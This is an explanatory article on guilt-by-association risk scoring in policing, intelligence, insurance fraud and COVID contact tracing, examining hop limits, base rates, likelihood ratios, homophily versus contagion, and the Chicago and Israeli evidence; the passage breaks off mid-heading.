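# Guilt by association in graph-based risk scoring and its failure modes

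## What it means to score people by their connections

Graph-based risk scoring estimates how likely a person is to be an offender, or to carry an infection, from the people and accounts connected to them. Police departments, intelligence agencies, insurers and health services have all built such systems. Some are software that runs over millions of records, and others are forms on which an officer adds up points. Computer scientists call the methods "guilt by association". *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches* (Koutra, Ke and colleagues, 2011) introduces them with the example of Smith, several of whose friends have committed petty thefts. Few people would be surprised to learn that Smith steals too. The methods treat each friend's thefts as weak evidence about Smith, and combine these pieces of evidence into a stronger signal.

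### Graphs, ties and hops

A graph is a set of people or accounts, called nodes, and the recorded connections between them, called ties. A tie might be a phone call, a shared address, a joint arrest or a payment. Suppose a graph connects four people in a chain. Ana is labelled as an offender, Ben knows Ana, Cara knows Ben, and Dan knows Cara. Nobody has recorded anything else about Ben, Cara or Dan, and Dan has never heard of Ana.

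Ana is the seed, the person who already carries a label and from whom scoring starts. A hop is one step along a tie, so Ben is one hop from Ana, Cara is two and Dan is three. The US National Security Agency (NSA) counted hops the same way in the telephone programme it ran under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016) gives an example in which a suspected terrorist's number calls a second number, which is a first-hop result, and the second calls a third, which is a second-hop result. The law allowed no more than two hops, so with Ana's phone as the seed, the agency could have obtained Ben's and Cara's numbers but not Dan's. A court would have had to find reasonable suspicion about Ana's number, but not about Ben's or Cara's.

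What counts as a tie is a choice. Under the House committee's report on the same act, which the national-security blog emptywheel (2015) reproduced, two people were not a hop apart merely because one appeared in the other's contact list, because their devices used the same wireless router, or because their phones had been near each other. If sharing a router did count, the router in a busy café would be a hub, a node with very many ties, and would link customers who have never spoken. Hubs also shorten distances. If Ana and Dan both telephone the same pharmacy, adding it to the graph moves Dan from three hops away to two, though nothing about Dan has changed.

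Risk scoring follows ties because of homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others who resemble them. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of research and found homophily in ties ranging from marriage to appearing together in public. It is stronger when two people share several kinds of tie. The sharpest divide the paper reports is by race and ethnicity, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one US national sample, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race. Any risk passed from Ana to her acquaintances will therefore fall mostly on people of her own race and age, whether or not they share her offence.

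The further claim that offenders associate with other offenders needs its own evidence for each kind of offence and each kind of tie. For insurance fraud, *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) describes collaboration among fraudsters as a "fundamental assumption" of the network approach.

Propagation means computing a person's score from the scores of those connected to them, repeatedly across the graph. Ana's score raises Ben's, which then raises Cara's. Formulas differ in how quickly this effect weakens with distance. Propagation doesn't require software. Under a 2021 Boston Police Department rule, a person gets two points for each recorded contact with a known gang associate and enters the department's gang database at ten points, unless reports of such street encounters are the only basis. *Unmasking the Boston Police Department's Gang Database*,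 a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a hypothetical teenager who gets four points for wearing blue clothes and a Chicago Bulls hat, and six more for talking to three schoolmates already in the database. Anyone officers later see with the teenager also gets two points.

### What four fields score

Counterterrorism agencies score phone numbers or people, mostly by their communications. In the NSA's programme, a phone call counted as a connection. Fortune (2024), relaying accounts from Israeli intelligence sources, reported that the Israeli military's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Its training data reportedly included communication patterns and social media connections. A guidebook by an Israeli intelligence commander suggests being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant as one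 feature, according to a +972 Magazine article cited by Common Dreams.

Fraud investigators score claims, customers and accounts. In car insurance, people are connected through collisions and vehicles. *An expert system for detecting automobile insurance fraud using social network analysis* (2011) gives each participant a suspicion score inferred partly from the scores of related participants. Its design drew on earlier findings that the assessment of a person's neighbour in the network helps to assess that person, whereas adding only the neighbour's attributes generally does not help and can make the result worse. Insurers can also combine this network information with ordinary facts about the policyholder and the claim.

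Gang units score or list individuals. They treat two people as connected if they were seen together, photographed in the same group or named in the same police report. The NYPD doesn't use a points system. According to its *Criminal Group Database* (2026), it adds people who admit membership or whom two independent and reliable sources identify as members during an investigation. The database also stores each person's "known associations".

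Contact tracing scores a person's exposure to an infection through physical proximity. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) examines the National Health Service's COVID-19 app for England and Wales, which multiplied scores for closeness, duration and the infected person's likely infectiousness. The seed, called the "index case", is someone whose infection a test has confirmed. In the line of four, Ben may get an alert because of his exposure to Ana, but Cara gets no alert on Ben's account until he tests positive. In Boston, Ben needs only enough points of his own to start giving points to Cara.

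### How a score comes about

Scoring people by their connections takes several steps. The builder has to measure how much more often a tie occurs among offenders than among other people (the likelihood ratio) to learn whether the tie is informative. Someone then labels the first suspects, called seeds, and the builder chooses which ties to follow and for how many hops. An algorithm, or an officer with a form, spreads the score along those ties. Someone sets the threshold above which a score counts as a flag, and someone acts on the flag. Mistakes carry into later steps more easily than they are traced back and corrected. If the police wrongly label Ana a suspect, the error affects the scores of Ben, Cara and Dan, and no later step requires anyone to look at Ana again.

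### Measuring whether a score is right

Suppose an insurer scores 1,000 customers, of whom 10 have committed fraud. The base rate, the share of the scored population that has the property sought, is 1%. The insurer's system flags 50 customers, of whom 8 are fraudsters and 42 are honest. The 42 honest customers are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of honest customers whom the system flags, here 42 out of 990, or about 4%. Precision is the share of flagged customers who are fraudsters, here 8 out of 50, or 16%. A manager told only the false positive rate could easily believe that a flagged customer is almost certainly guilty, when most flagged customers are honest.

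AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen offender above a randomly chosen non-offender, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ferretti and colleagues used the duration of exposure and the background level of infection to rank people notified by the NHS app, and reached an AUC of 0.73. This means that a contact who later reported a positive test ranked above one who did not about 73% of the time. Because AUC averages over the whole ranking, a system can have a high AUC and still place innocent people at the very top, where investigators look.

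A system is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted thing happens. If it gives 200 people a 5% chance each of having some property, about 10 of them should have it. The NHS app's score was not a probability, but researchers compared it with later test results and found that the chance of a reported transmission rose almost exactly in proportion to the score. A health service could therefore turn the score into a probability and check it. Nobody can do that with Boston's ten points, because they don't correspond to any stated probability and there is no equivalent test for gang membership. According to *Unmasking the Boston Police Department's Gang Database*, the department has not explained why its factors and weights reliably indicate gang affiliation.

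### Leads, rankings and decisions

The same score can be used to suggest whom to look at, to rank people when attention is limited, or to make a decision about a person. How much error is tolerable depends on the use.

A score used as a lead only points an investigator towards someone. NYPD policy describes an entry in the department's database as "simply an investigative lead", which is not on its own grounds for a stop or an arrest. The Legal Aid Society, which has brought a class action against the database, disputes that this is what happens in practice, and alleges that the gang label leads officers to surveil, detain and interrogate the people who carry it. Neither the policy nor the allegation establishes how officers behave. But the policy does confirm that when an officer searches the department's main data system for information connected to someone in the database, the listing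 appears, along with the name of the group. An officer who looks up Ben for some unrelated reason will see it.

Fraud detection usually uses scores to rank cases. An insurer has more claims than its investigators can check, so it has to choose which to open first. Ranking Ben's claim highly only requires judging that it is more worth an afternoon's work than the next one, not that he is a fraudster. If the ranking is wrong, the harm is limited to a late payment for Ben and a wasted afternoon for the insurer, provided the investigator assesses the claim afresh and doesn't treat the score as partial proof of fraud.

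A score can trigger action without any further inquiry. In the UK, manual and digital contact tracing together produced more than 20 million notifications and quarantine requests. Crossing the threshold was enough to prompt a request, and an error usually meant some days at home. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) attached far heavier consequences to a score. It gave US officers a form for deciding whether a Venezuelan citizen belongs to the gang Tren de Aragua. Living with known members is worth two points, appearing in group photographs with at least two of them is worth another two, and exchanging messages with them is worth six. At eight points the officer validates the person as a member, and once a supervisor approves, the memo directs removal from the country with no hearing, appeal or judicial review. Officers must consult a supervisor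 and government lawyers before validating anyone whose points all come from symbols and association. But messages count under a different heading, so someone who lives with known members and texts them can reach eight points without that extra consultation.

Scores created for one purpose are also used for others. Boston's rule describes the city's database as an aid to investigating gang crime, but immigration authorities have used its records to detain people. People whom Lavender scored highly became potential targets for assassination, and intelligence sources cited by Fortune said that little human review followed. If that account is accurate, people treated a ranking as a decision without adding the evidence a decision needs.

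### Evidence of an offence, or the offence itself

Most of these systems use a tie as evidence of something else. An insurer, for example, wants to know whether Ben staged a collision. It has no objection to his knowing Ana, but their acquaintance makes it somewhat more or less probable that he did. The collision is a separate fact, which an investigator can examine without mentioning Ana.

Some rules allow action against a person because of the association itself. Membership of a banned group is the clearest example, and the Tren de Aragua memo relies on it. An officer must establish the person's age, citizenship, immigration status and membership, but does not have to show that the person did anything for the gang. Recorded ties are still only evidence of membership. Being photographed with two members does not make Ben a member, and neither does living in the same house as them. But because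 membership is itself a kind of tie, it is much harder to find a fact that would clear Ben without depending on whom he knows.

Gang databases treat association both as the thing to detect and as a predictor of crime. Boston's rule, for example, is meant to identify people who associate as a gang "and thus are likely to engage in" crime. That prediction may be wrong, and listing more associates doesn't test it. Contact tracing avoids this problem because knowing an infected person is no offence and the virus does spread through contact. Guilt doesn't spread that way, so if Ben knows Ana, an offender, this counts against him only to the extent that people who know offenders offend more often than people who don't, which researchers can measure.

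## When a tie to an offender is evidence about a person

If people who know offenders do offend more often than people who don't, there are at least five possible reasons, and they support different conclusions about Ben. He may have befriended Ana because they were alike, or Ana may have changed him. They may live in the same conditions or have committed an offence together. Or the police may have a record of their tie mainly because both spend time where officers patrol.

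### What each explanation would let one infer

Under homophily, Ana's record is indirect evidence of a trait or circumstance Ben had before the friendship, such as a taste for risk or a shortage of money. An investigator who already has Ben's own record, or can observe the trait or circumstance directly, learns much less from Ana's.

If Ana influenced Ben, perhaps by showing him how a fraud works, a friendship that ended before her first offence should count for almost nothing, and a close one that continued afterwards should count for more. Stopping Ana would also lower Ben's risk, which it wouldn't do if the two were merely alike.

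Shared surroundings raise the risk of everyone exposed to them. If Ben and Ana live on a street with few jobs and many guns, neighbours who have never met Ana face the same risk as Ben. A system that already uses his address and then adds points for his tie to Ana counts the street's effect twice. Surroundings can also create the tie. In *Longitudinal Associations Between Peer Risk and Promotive Factors and Exposure*, a study of 479 Black adolescents, those who had seen someone shot later reported more delinquent friends, but having delinquent friends did not predict later seeing someone shot.

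A joint arrest may mean that Ana and Ben committed a burglary together. This is the strongest of the five inferences, and an investigator can check it against fingerprints or phone records, but it applies only to that burglary. The arrest is weaker evidence about what Ben will do next year. Officers may also arrest everyone in a car when only one person had drugs.

Patrols affect which ties appear in the data, and so far as they explain a tie, it is evidence about the police rather than about Ben. Two friends who smoke cannabis on a heavily policed corner can be arrested together, while two who smoke in a back garden almost never will be. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used a sample of people with recent entries in Chicago police records. Black residents appeared in it four times as often as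 white residents, though each group makes up roughly a third of the city. If officers then watch Ana's known associates more closely, they will find more offences among them than among equally guilty strangers, and the measured association will grow without any change in behaviour.

### Why homophily and influence are hard to separate

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that when an unrecorded trait affects both who befriends whom and how people behave, data on friendships and behaviour cannot separate influence from homophily without strong further assumptions. In the paper's example, Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. Joey may have inspired Ian (influence), they may have met through a shared love of thrills (homophily), or they may both have been standing on a bridge that was falling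 down.

In a hypothetical town, half the young men are reckless and half are cautious. Nobody has recorded which are which, and each man has one friend, who is the same type as him. In any year a reckless man has a 20% chance of offending and a cautious man 2%, whatever his friend does. If Ben's friend offended last year, the friend is probably reckless, so Ben probably is too, and Ben's chance of offending this year is about 18%. If the friend did not offend, Ben's chance is about 10%.

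In a second hypothetical town, the men are all alike. Each has a 10% chance of offending, which rises to 18% if his friend offended the year before. A researcher who compares pairs of friends gets the same two figures in both towns. But stopping Ben's friend from offending would lower Ben's risk only in the second town.

Adding Ben's own past behaviour does not solve the problem, because one quiet year is weak evidence that he is cautious. Recording other traits solves it only if they capture every part of the hidden trait that affects behaviour, or every part that affects friendship. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), the network data available to researchers are highly unlikely to include enough of these other traits.

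Lopsided correlations in one-sided friendships can appear without any influence between friends. Some researchers had hoped to use them as a sign of influence because, if Ben names Ana as a friend and she doesn't name him, influence should run mostly from her to him. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still got lopsided correlations. They also found the opposite error, in which a trait that has no effect on behaviour can come to predict it when people merely imitate their friends.

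Newer studies partly get around the result but do not overturn it. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) shows that the order in which people act can reveal influence if no unrecorded factor confounds the comparison, which is a strong assumption. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, calculates how strong hidden similarity would have to be to explain away an apparent influence. Among US legislators voting on the 2008 bank rescue, mild hidden similarity was not enough to do so. Clark's approach is probably more useful for a risk score, because nobody can list every trait that offenders share.

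Experiments avoid the difficulty. *A Preliminary Analysis of Spillovers in READI Chicago* (Craig, Heller and Rao, 2022) uses a trial that offered 18 months of supported work and therapy to a randomly chosen part of a group of 2,456 men at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Chance therefore also decided which of the men's associates had a friend who received the offer. Among associates outside the trial whom police had previously arrested with one of the men, drug arrests were 35% lower if the friend received the offer. That is good evidence of influence on drug offending, or at least on arrests for it. Serious violence was too rare for a clear answer, and was about half as common among these associates as among the men in the trial.

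Craig, Heller and Rao (2024), in *Using Network Data to Measure Social Returns and Improve Targeting*, pooled this trial with three others in Chicago. Their preliminary estimates show effects on violence mostly among associates who were themselves in one of the trials. Reductions in violence spread through looser, denser networks such as shared classes, but in closer relationships one person's violence tended to rise as the other's fell. A scoring system that always adds points for a violent associate cannot represent this difference between types of tie.

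The cause of a resemblance may not matter much for ranking people, because a friend's record predicts Ben's behaviour equally well in both imaginary towns. The cause does matter when someone restrains Ana in the hope of changing Ben, or uses the score in a place where friendships form for other reasons.

### How much one tie is worth

A tie's likelihood ratio is the share of offenders who have it divided by the share of non-offenders who do. A ratio of 1 means the tie is uninformative. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 100 have committed an offence. If 40% of those offenders and 2% of everyone else have a recorded tie to an offender, the ratio is 20, which is a strong association.

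Then 40 offenders and 1,998 innocent people have the tie. Ben is one of these 2,038 people, so his probability of guilt is 40 in 2,038, or about 2%. The tie has made his guilt nearly twenty times as probable, but about 98% of the people who have it are innocent. The calculation is quicker with odds. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, here 20, gives the odds after it, so 1:999 becomes 20:999. The ratio would have to be 999 for guilt to be as likely as innocence. An investigator cannot reach that figure by multiplying the ratios of several ties to the same circle of friends, because those ties largely provide the same evidence.

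A common tie cannot have a high likelihood ratio. If half of all innocent people have a tie, the ratio cannot exceed 2 even if every offender has it. The same limit applies to predicting who will become a victim. Kravitz-Wirtz and Aubel (2026), in *Socially proximate firearm violence across the life course*, surveyed 3,531 California adults and found that 20.7% personally knew someone whom another person had intentionally shot. As a predictor of being shot, that tie can have a ratio of at most about 5 among California adults. Among Black Californians, 51.3% had such a tie by the age of 45, so the limit is about 2. A rule that gives everyone the same points for knowing a victim will therefore tend to overstate the risk of people in groups where knowing one is most common.

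### What researchers found in Chicago

The best evidence that ties predict anything about violence comes from Chicago. *Tragic, but not random* (Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto, 2015) linked people whom police had arrested together over six years and matched them to records of gunshot victims. Of the city's nonfatal gunshot victims, 70% belonged to co-arrest networks that contained less than 6% of its population, so membership was about 12 times as common among victims as among residents generally. Within the networks, each 1% increase in a person's exposure to victims went with a roughly 1.1% increase in their own odds of injury, and the association extended to people two or three links away.

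Part of that 12 reflects the arrest rather than the tie, because everyone in a co-arrest network has been arrested. Race and neighbourhood also matter. Chicago magazine, reporting figures from the same research, put the rate of nonfatal gunshot injury at 1.62 per 100,000 for white residents and 112.83 for Black residents. Because people tend to form ties within their own race, a gap that large will make victims cluster in a network whether or not violence passes between friends.

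Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017), in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, tried to measure how much gun violence spreads between associates. They took the largest connected part of a network linking people who had been arrested together, which held 138,163 people. They fitted a model in which each shooting raises the risk that the victim's associates will be shot, by an amount that fades with time and with distance in the network. The model attributed 63.1% of 11,123 shootings to contagion. On average, victims were shot 125 days after the associate who most exposed them to the risk.

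The timing of the shootings is the most persuasive evidence for contagion. A lasting taste for risk would explain why two friends both suffer gunshot wounds, but not why they suffer them within a few months of each other. A feud that endangers both friends in the same summer would also explain the timing, without either friend passing anything to the other. The researchers tested homophily and shared surroundings as explanations and judged them insufficient. But the 63.1% attributed to contagion depends on the form of their model, and the effect of an unrecorded feud would be counted as contagion. It is safer to read the study as evidence that shootings cluster in time among associates than as a measure of how many shootings spread from one friend to another.

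The same data give a measured likelihood ratio for a single tie. About 7% of the people in the network were gunshot victims. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the share was almost 18% among those with a close friend who was a victim, where "close friend" means someone arrested with them. Converting both shares to odds gives a ratio of about 2.9. If Ben is in the network, learning that his associate was shot therefore roughly triples his odds of being a victim, but he still has more than an 80% chance of not being one over the eight years.

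Green and colleagues also used their model to pick out the 1% of people at highest risk each day. Using ties and demographic facts together, it captured 728 of the shootings, compared with 475 using demographic facts alone. Heller and colleagues point out two problems with this result. Some of the ties came from arrests made after the day of the prediction, so nobody could have used them at the time. Green and colleagues also tested the model on the data they had used to build it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is.

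Heller and colleagues avoided both problems. They trained a model on 1,411 facts about each person, including the arrests and injuries of associates up to two hops away, and used it to predict who among 327,181 people would be shot in the 18 months from April 2018. Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 were shot and 417 were not. That rate of 16.6% was 106 times the rate for the whole city, and it is the strongest evidence in this literature that police records can predict victims.

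To learn which facts mattered, the researchers rebuilt the model without some of them and counted the victims among the 4,244 people with the highest scores.

| Information used | Victims among the top 4,244 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 486 |
| Everything except facts about associates | 483 |
| Everything except the person's own arrests | 432 |
| Neither associates nor own arrests | 383 |

Without the network data, the model identified three fewer victims, a difference well within what chance could produce. In a variant that kept people in the test group out of the training data, it identified 28 fewer, which chance could also explain. But when the model had no access to a person's own arrests, adding facts about associates helped it identify 49 more victims. Ben's ties are useful mainly as a substitute for information about Ben. The result covers only ties from police records, which depend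 partly on a person's own arrests, so phone calls or family ties might add more. Still, anyone who wants to add points for associates to a score that already includes the person's own history should have to show that those points improve it.

### Victims and offenders

These three studies predict only who will be shot. Ben Green, the lead author of the 2017 study, told Communications of the ACM that his team had studied "who was getting shot" and not who was shooting. Readers can easily miss this distinction. Chicago Policy Review's *Using Social Networks to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) described the team as trying to predict both victims and people who commit gun crimes, although the model contained no outcome for offending. Chicago's police went further and combined the two risks in a single ranking, the Strategic Subject List.

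The risk of being shot and the risk of shooting someone do overlap. Among the 500 people whom Heller and colleagues scored highest for being shot, police arrested 32 (6.4%) for a shooting in the same 18 months, about 35 times the rate in the full sample. But an officer who treated the list as a list of shooters would be including 468 people whom police did not arrest for a shooting in that period. Some of them may have shot someone and escaped arrest, since fewer than 10% of Chicago's nonfatal shootings in the early 2010s led to an arrest. That number is unknown, so nobody can calculate how accurate the list would be as a list of offenders.

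Heller and colleagues chose to predict victims because Illinois hospitals must report gunshot wounds, so the records contain nearly all of them, whoever the victim is, while arrests depend on whom officers investigate. The model's predicted risks of being shot were about right on average for Black residents, despite their heavy presence in police records. That result does not show that predictions of offending would be accurate too, and there is no reliable count of offending to check them against. The researchers conclude that their findings provide "no basis" for treating the risk of being shot and the risk of offending as interchangeable.

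The misreading also changes what happens to the person. Suppose someone shoots Ana, and Ben's score rises because he is her friend. The score means that Ben may be in danger and might want help. If an officer misreads it as a prediction that he will offend, Ben becomes a suspect because someone attacked his friend, and the officer may stop and search him. In a presentation of their work, Green and colleagues recommended social services for potential victims and advised against extra police surveillance. In the Chicago programme of work and therapy, which followed that approach, community organisations rather than the police received the names that a closely related model had picked out. Offering Ben a job he doesn't need wastes money but doesn't restrict his liberty, as an unneeded search would.

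Direct evidence on offending is thinner. *A Within-Individual Examination of the Predictors of Gun Carrying During Adolescence* compared young men with themselves at different ages, which rules out fixed traits as the explanation. A young man was more likely to carry a gun at times when his friends carried them. But a new threat in the neighbourhood could lead all of them to arm themselves at once. Most people who carry a gun also never shoot anyone. None of the Chicago studies measured how much more common a tie to a shooter is among people who shoot than among people who don't, so they give an officer no likelihood ratio to apply to Ben as a suspect.

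## How contact tracing measured the risk that passes along a tie

Health services can measure how much risk of infection passes along a tie, which the Chicago studies could not do for offending. Epidemiologists know how the coronavirus gets from Ana to Ben, a phone can record how long they spent near each other, and a test a few days later shows whether Ben has caught it. Scoring by association should therefore work well here if it works well anywhere. Two national systems, one in England and Wales and one in Israel, produced enough data to check.

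### The NHS app's score

The NHS COVID-19 app split the time Ben's phone spent near Ana's into windows of up to 30 minutes. It scored each window by multiplying numbers for proximity, duration and infectiousness. On the scale that Ferretti and colleagues use, 15 minutes at two metres from someone of standard infectiousness scores 1. The score doubles if the time doubles and quadruples if the distance is halved to one metre, but it doesn't rise further at closer distances. The number for infectiousness is 0, 1 or 2.5, depending on how long before or after Ana's first symptoms they met. A window can therefore score at most 20. The app alerted Ben if any window scored above 1.11.

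| Ben's time near Ana | Proximity × duration × infectiousness | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes at 1 metre, standard infectiousness | 4 × 0.67 × 1 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 15 minutes at 2 metres, standard infectiousness | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1.0 | No |
| 30 minutes at 4 metres, standard infectiousness | 0.25 × 2 × 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 30 minutes at 4 metres, high infectiousness | 0.25 × 2 × 2.5 | 1.25 | Yes |

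Alerts depended only on the highest-scoring window. If Ben worked all day at a desk four metres from Ana while she had standard infectiousness, no window would score above 0.5, so he would get no alert, but 17 minutes at two metres would trigger one. Total exposure time predicted infection better than the highest window score did.

Ferretti and colleagues studied 7 million contacts whom the app notified between April 2021 and February 2022. About 240,000 of them, or 3.4%, then reported a positive test. Some would have caught the virus anyway, from people the app had not detected. The researchers estimated this background risk from app users in the same area who had not had a recent alert, and subtracted it. This accounts for shared surroundings that differ between districts, but not for a badly ventilated office that Ana and Ben share.

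After the subtraction, each hour near an infected person added about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of a reported infection. The rise slowed after a few hours but continued over several days. Within a single window, each point of score added about 0.3 percentage points. If Ben's score just reached the threshold, he had roughly a one in 300 chance of catching the virus in that window and reporting it, yet he got the same alert as someone who had spent the weekend in Ana's house.

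Most transmissions came from a small share of the ties. The researchers treated anyone exposed for at least eight hours in one day as a household contact. These contacts were 6% of the total and accounted for about 40% of transmissions. Contacts outside the household who met the infected person on several days were another 14% of contacts and accounted for 24% of transmissions. The remaining 80% of contacts accounted for about a third of transmissions.

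Half of all contacts lasted 40 minutes or less, but 82% of transmissions came from exposures of more than an hour. The researchers conclude that a one-hour threshold would have kept more than 80% of contact tracing's effectiveness and spared more than half of the people the app notified. But the AUC was only 0.73, and the app did not record ventilation or immunity, which also affect who gets infected.

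All these percentages include only reported infections. Many infected users never took a test or did not enter the result in the app, and UK adults had two to three times as many infections as confirmed cases in that period. The true risk per hour was therefore higher than 1.1%. Comparisons between kinds of contact are more reliable, but people may be more likely to get tested when the infected person is someone close to them, which would exaggerate the difference between households and strangers.

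### Israel's phone tracking

In March 2020 the Israeli government gave a similar job to the Shin Bet, its internal security service. The service already collected the locations, browsing history, and call and text records of everyone who used the country's phone networks, but not the content of their calls and texts. According to Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021), it had reportedly used this surveillance tool for two decades and had tracked militants with it. The Health Ministry sent the service patients' names and phone numbers. The service searched for people who had been within two metres of a patient for at least 15 minutes, and the ministry texted them an order to quarantine.

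The State Comptroller of Israel, the country's public auditor, published the results in *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. By 3 August 2020 the service had flagged 499,577 contacts of 43,250 patients. Of these contacts, 17,719 tested positive, or about 3.5%. This figure is the method's precision, though the service called it the "signal-noise" ratio. When investigators instead asked patients whom they had met, about 24% of the contacts they found tested positive.

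That comparison is unfair to the phone tool. The service left out patients' close relatives, who are the people most likely to catch the virus, because it assumed they would quarantine anyway. The investigators included them. The service also replied that its ratio had since risen to 4.6%, and Health Ministry figures that adjusted for relatives and duplicate records put it at 7.3% for the period from July. The auditor accepted that relatives explained part of the gap but not all of it. The 3.5% figure is also a minimum, because only 20.7% of people who received a quarantine text had taken a test, according to Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies*.

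A better comparison separates out the contacts whom both methods found. The first row below is based on counts from Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, and the last two are based on counts from the full Hebrew audit by the State Comptroller of Israel (2020).

| How the contact came to light | Contacts | Tested positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone data only (July to early September 2020) | 486,622 | 25,432 | 5% |
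| Questioning only (July to 26 August 2020) | 132,762 | 28,043 | 21% |
| Both (July to 26 August 2020) | 39,499 | 13,177 | 33% |

Contacts found by both methods were about six times as likely to test positive as those found by phone data alone. Relatives probably explain little of the 33%, because the service tried to exclude them. A likelier reason is that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which will seldom pick out the same person. For example, a phone can seem close to someone on the other side of a wall, and a patient can misremember a lunch.

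Before the programme began, Health Ministry officials said they needed locations accurate to two metres, and that data that included people who had not been near a patient would not help them. The service's tools could not produce phone data that accurate. In July 2020 the service's deputy head said it was hard to tell higher-risk contacts from lower-risk ones. Someone who had passed a patient in a shopping centre therefore got the same order as someone who had shared a table with one.

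Some searches also started from the wrong person. Clinics often recorded the phone number of whoever would receive the test result, such as a relative, a doctor or a care home manager. If the service tracked that number, it found the contacts of someone who might never have been ill. Israel National News relayed a report that this had happened and that the authorities had released the people affected.

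### What the appeals showed

In the first week of July 2020 the ministry texted 70,949 people. About a third appealed, and the ministry upheld 54% of the appeals, releasing close to 12,000 people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*. *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020) gives a success rate of 62% for July and August together.

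Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz infer from the appeals that between 17% and 24% of the tool's quarantine orders were false positives. The estimate is shaky and could be too high or too low. Service officials told the State Comptroller that about half of appeals succeeded, almost always because people declared that they had kept their distance, not necessarily because the location was wrong. Some of those declarations were probably untrue. But two thirds of the people texted in that first week never appealed, and some of them must have had good grounds. The estimate also covers only people who had no close contact with a patient. It leaves out real contacts who were quarantined but turned out to be healthy, because only a test can identify them.

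### What the tool found

The same tool found a large share of the epidemic's cases. The 17,719 infected contacts were 28.5% of all patients whose details the service had received, and the service estimated that it had located 40% to 60% of patients who were not relatives of another patient. Phone data can identify strangers on a bus whom a patient could not name. From July to early September, phone data alone identified 26% of the country's confirmed cases. About 19 people received quarantine orders for each of those cases.

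Whether that was justified depends on what else the ministry could have done. The auditor recommended strengthening the interviews and using the phone data in them, so that an investigator would ask about a suspected meeting before anyone had to stay at home. By late January 2021, interviews and phone tracking had together identified 48% of 598,207 confirmed cases as contacts before their diagnosis, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021). Israel's High Court eventually restricted the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with investigators, Israel National News reported.

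### Testing instead of quarantine

In the UK, contact tracers and the app together sent more than 1.5 million notifications and quarantine requests in the busiest week of July 2021. Contacts in England had to isolate for ten days. If everyone had complied in full, that week's notices would have led to up to 15 million days of isolation, mostly for people who did not have the virus.

In a trial running at the time, Love, Ready and colleagues (2022, *Daily use of lateral flow devices by contacts of confirmed COVID-19 cases*) randomly assigned nearly 50,000 adult contacts in England either to isolate for ten days or to take a rapid test each day for a week. People in the testing group did not have to isolate for 24 hours after a negative result. In the isolation group, 10.1% tested positive, so about nine in ten were ordered to stay at home without being infected. In the testing group, 8.9%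 tested positive.

The key measure was how often infected people in each group passed the virus on. Among their contacts, 7.5% caught it in the isolation group and 6.3% in the testing group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept testing if its rate was no more than 1.9 percentage points higher. The rate was 1.2 points lower, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 2.3 points lower.

A second trial, in 201 English secondary schools and colleges, had similar but less certain results. In *A cluster-randomised trial of the impact of a policy of daily testing*, Young, Eyre and colleagues found similar rates of symptomatic infection whether schools sent contacts home or let them attend after a negative test. Only about 2% of school contacts had the virus. Pupils missed 1.5% of school days for COVID-related reasons in the testing schools and 1.8% in the others, but chance could explain the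 difference, and only 42% of eligible contacts took part. The review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* rates the certainty of the overall evidence for daily testing as moderate, partly because one modelling study concluded that the policy could not contain outbreaks.

Contact tracing can also respond more mildly to weaker ties. Ferretti and colleagues calculated that giving people with intermediate exposure an "amber" notice and a test, instead of quarantining them, could cut the social and economic burden by 30% to 50% with about the same effect on the epidemic.

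### Ties that expire

Ben's meeting with Ana becomes weaker evidence that he is infected with each day that he stays well. Wilson, Aviles and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 Infection Risk Within the Google/Apple Exposure Notification Framework*, modelled the chance that a contact without symptoms is infectious or will become so. In their model, this chance falls about 11-fold over a 14-day quarantine. If Ben's risk starts at 5.5%, it falls to about 0.5% without him having to prove that he is uninfected.

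A negative test brings a contact's estimated risk down faster. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contacts have the virus, and a test detects 70% of infections and never flags a healthy person. The test finds 35 of the infected people and misses 15. The other 965 contacts all test negative, so each has about a 1.6% chance of being infected, down from 5% before the test. Wilson and colleagues propose that health authorities use these updated risks to decide whom to quarantine and when to release them.

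A tie can stay in a database after it has lost its value as evidence, and a later search may pick it up. Israeli rules required the Shin Bet to delete contact data after seven days, a limit later extended to 14. In April 2020 the service discovered that its routine backups had been copying the files, and it deleted the copies. The auditor also found that the Shin Bet had kept the details of appeals past the 14-day limit.

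### Which of these safeguards police could have

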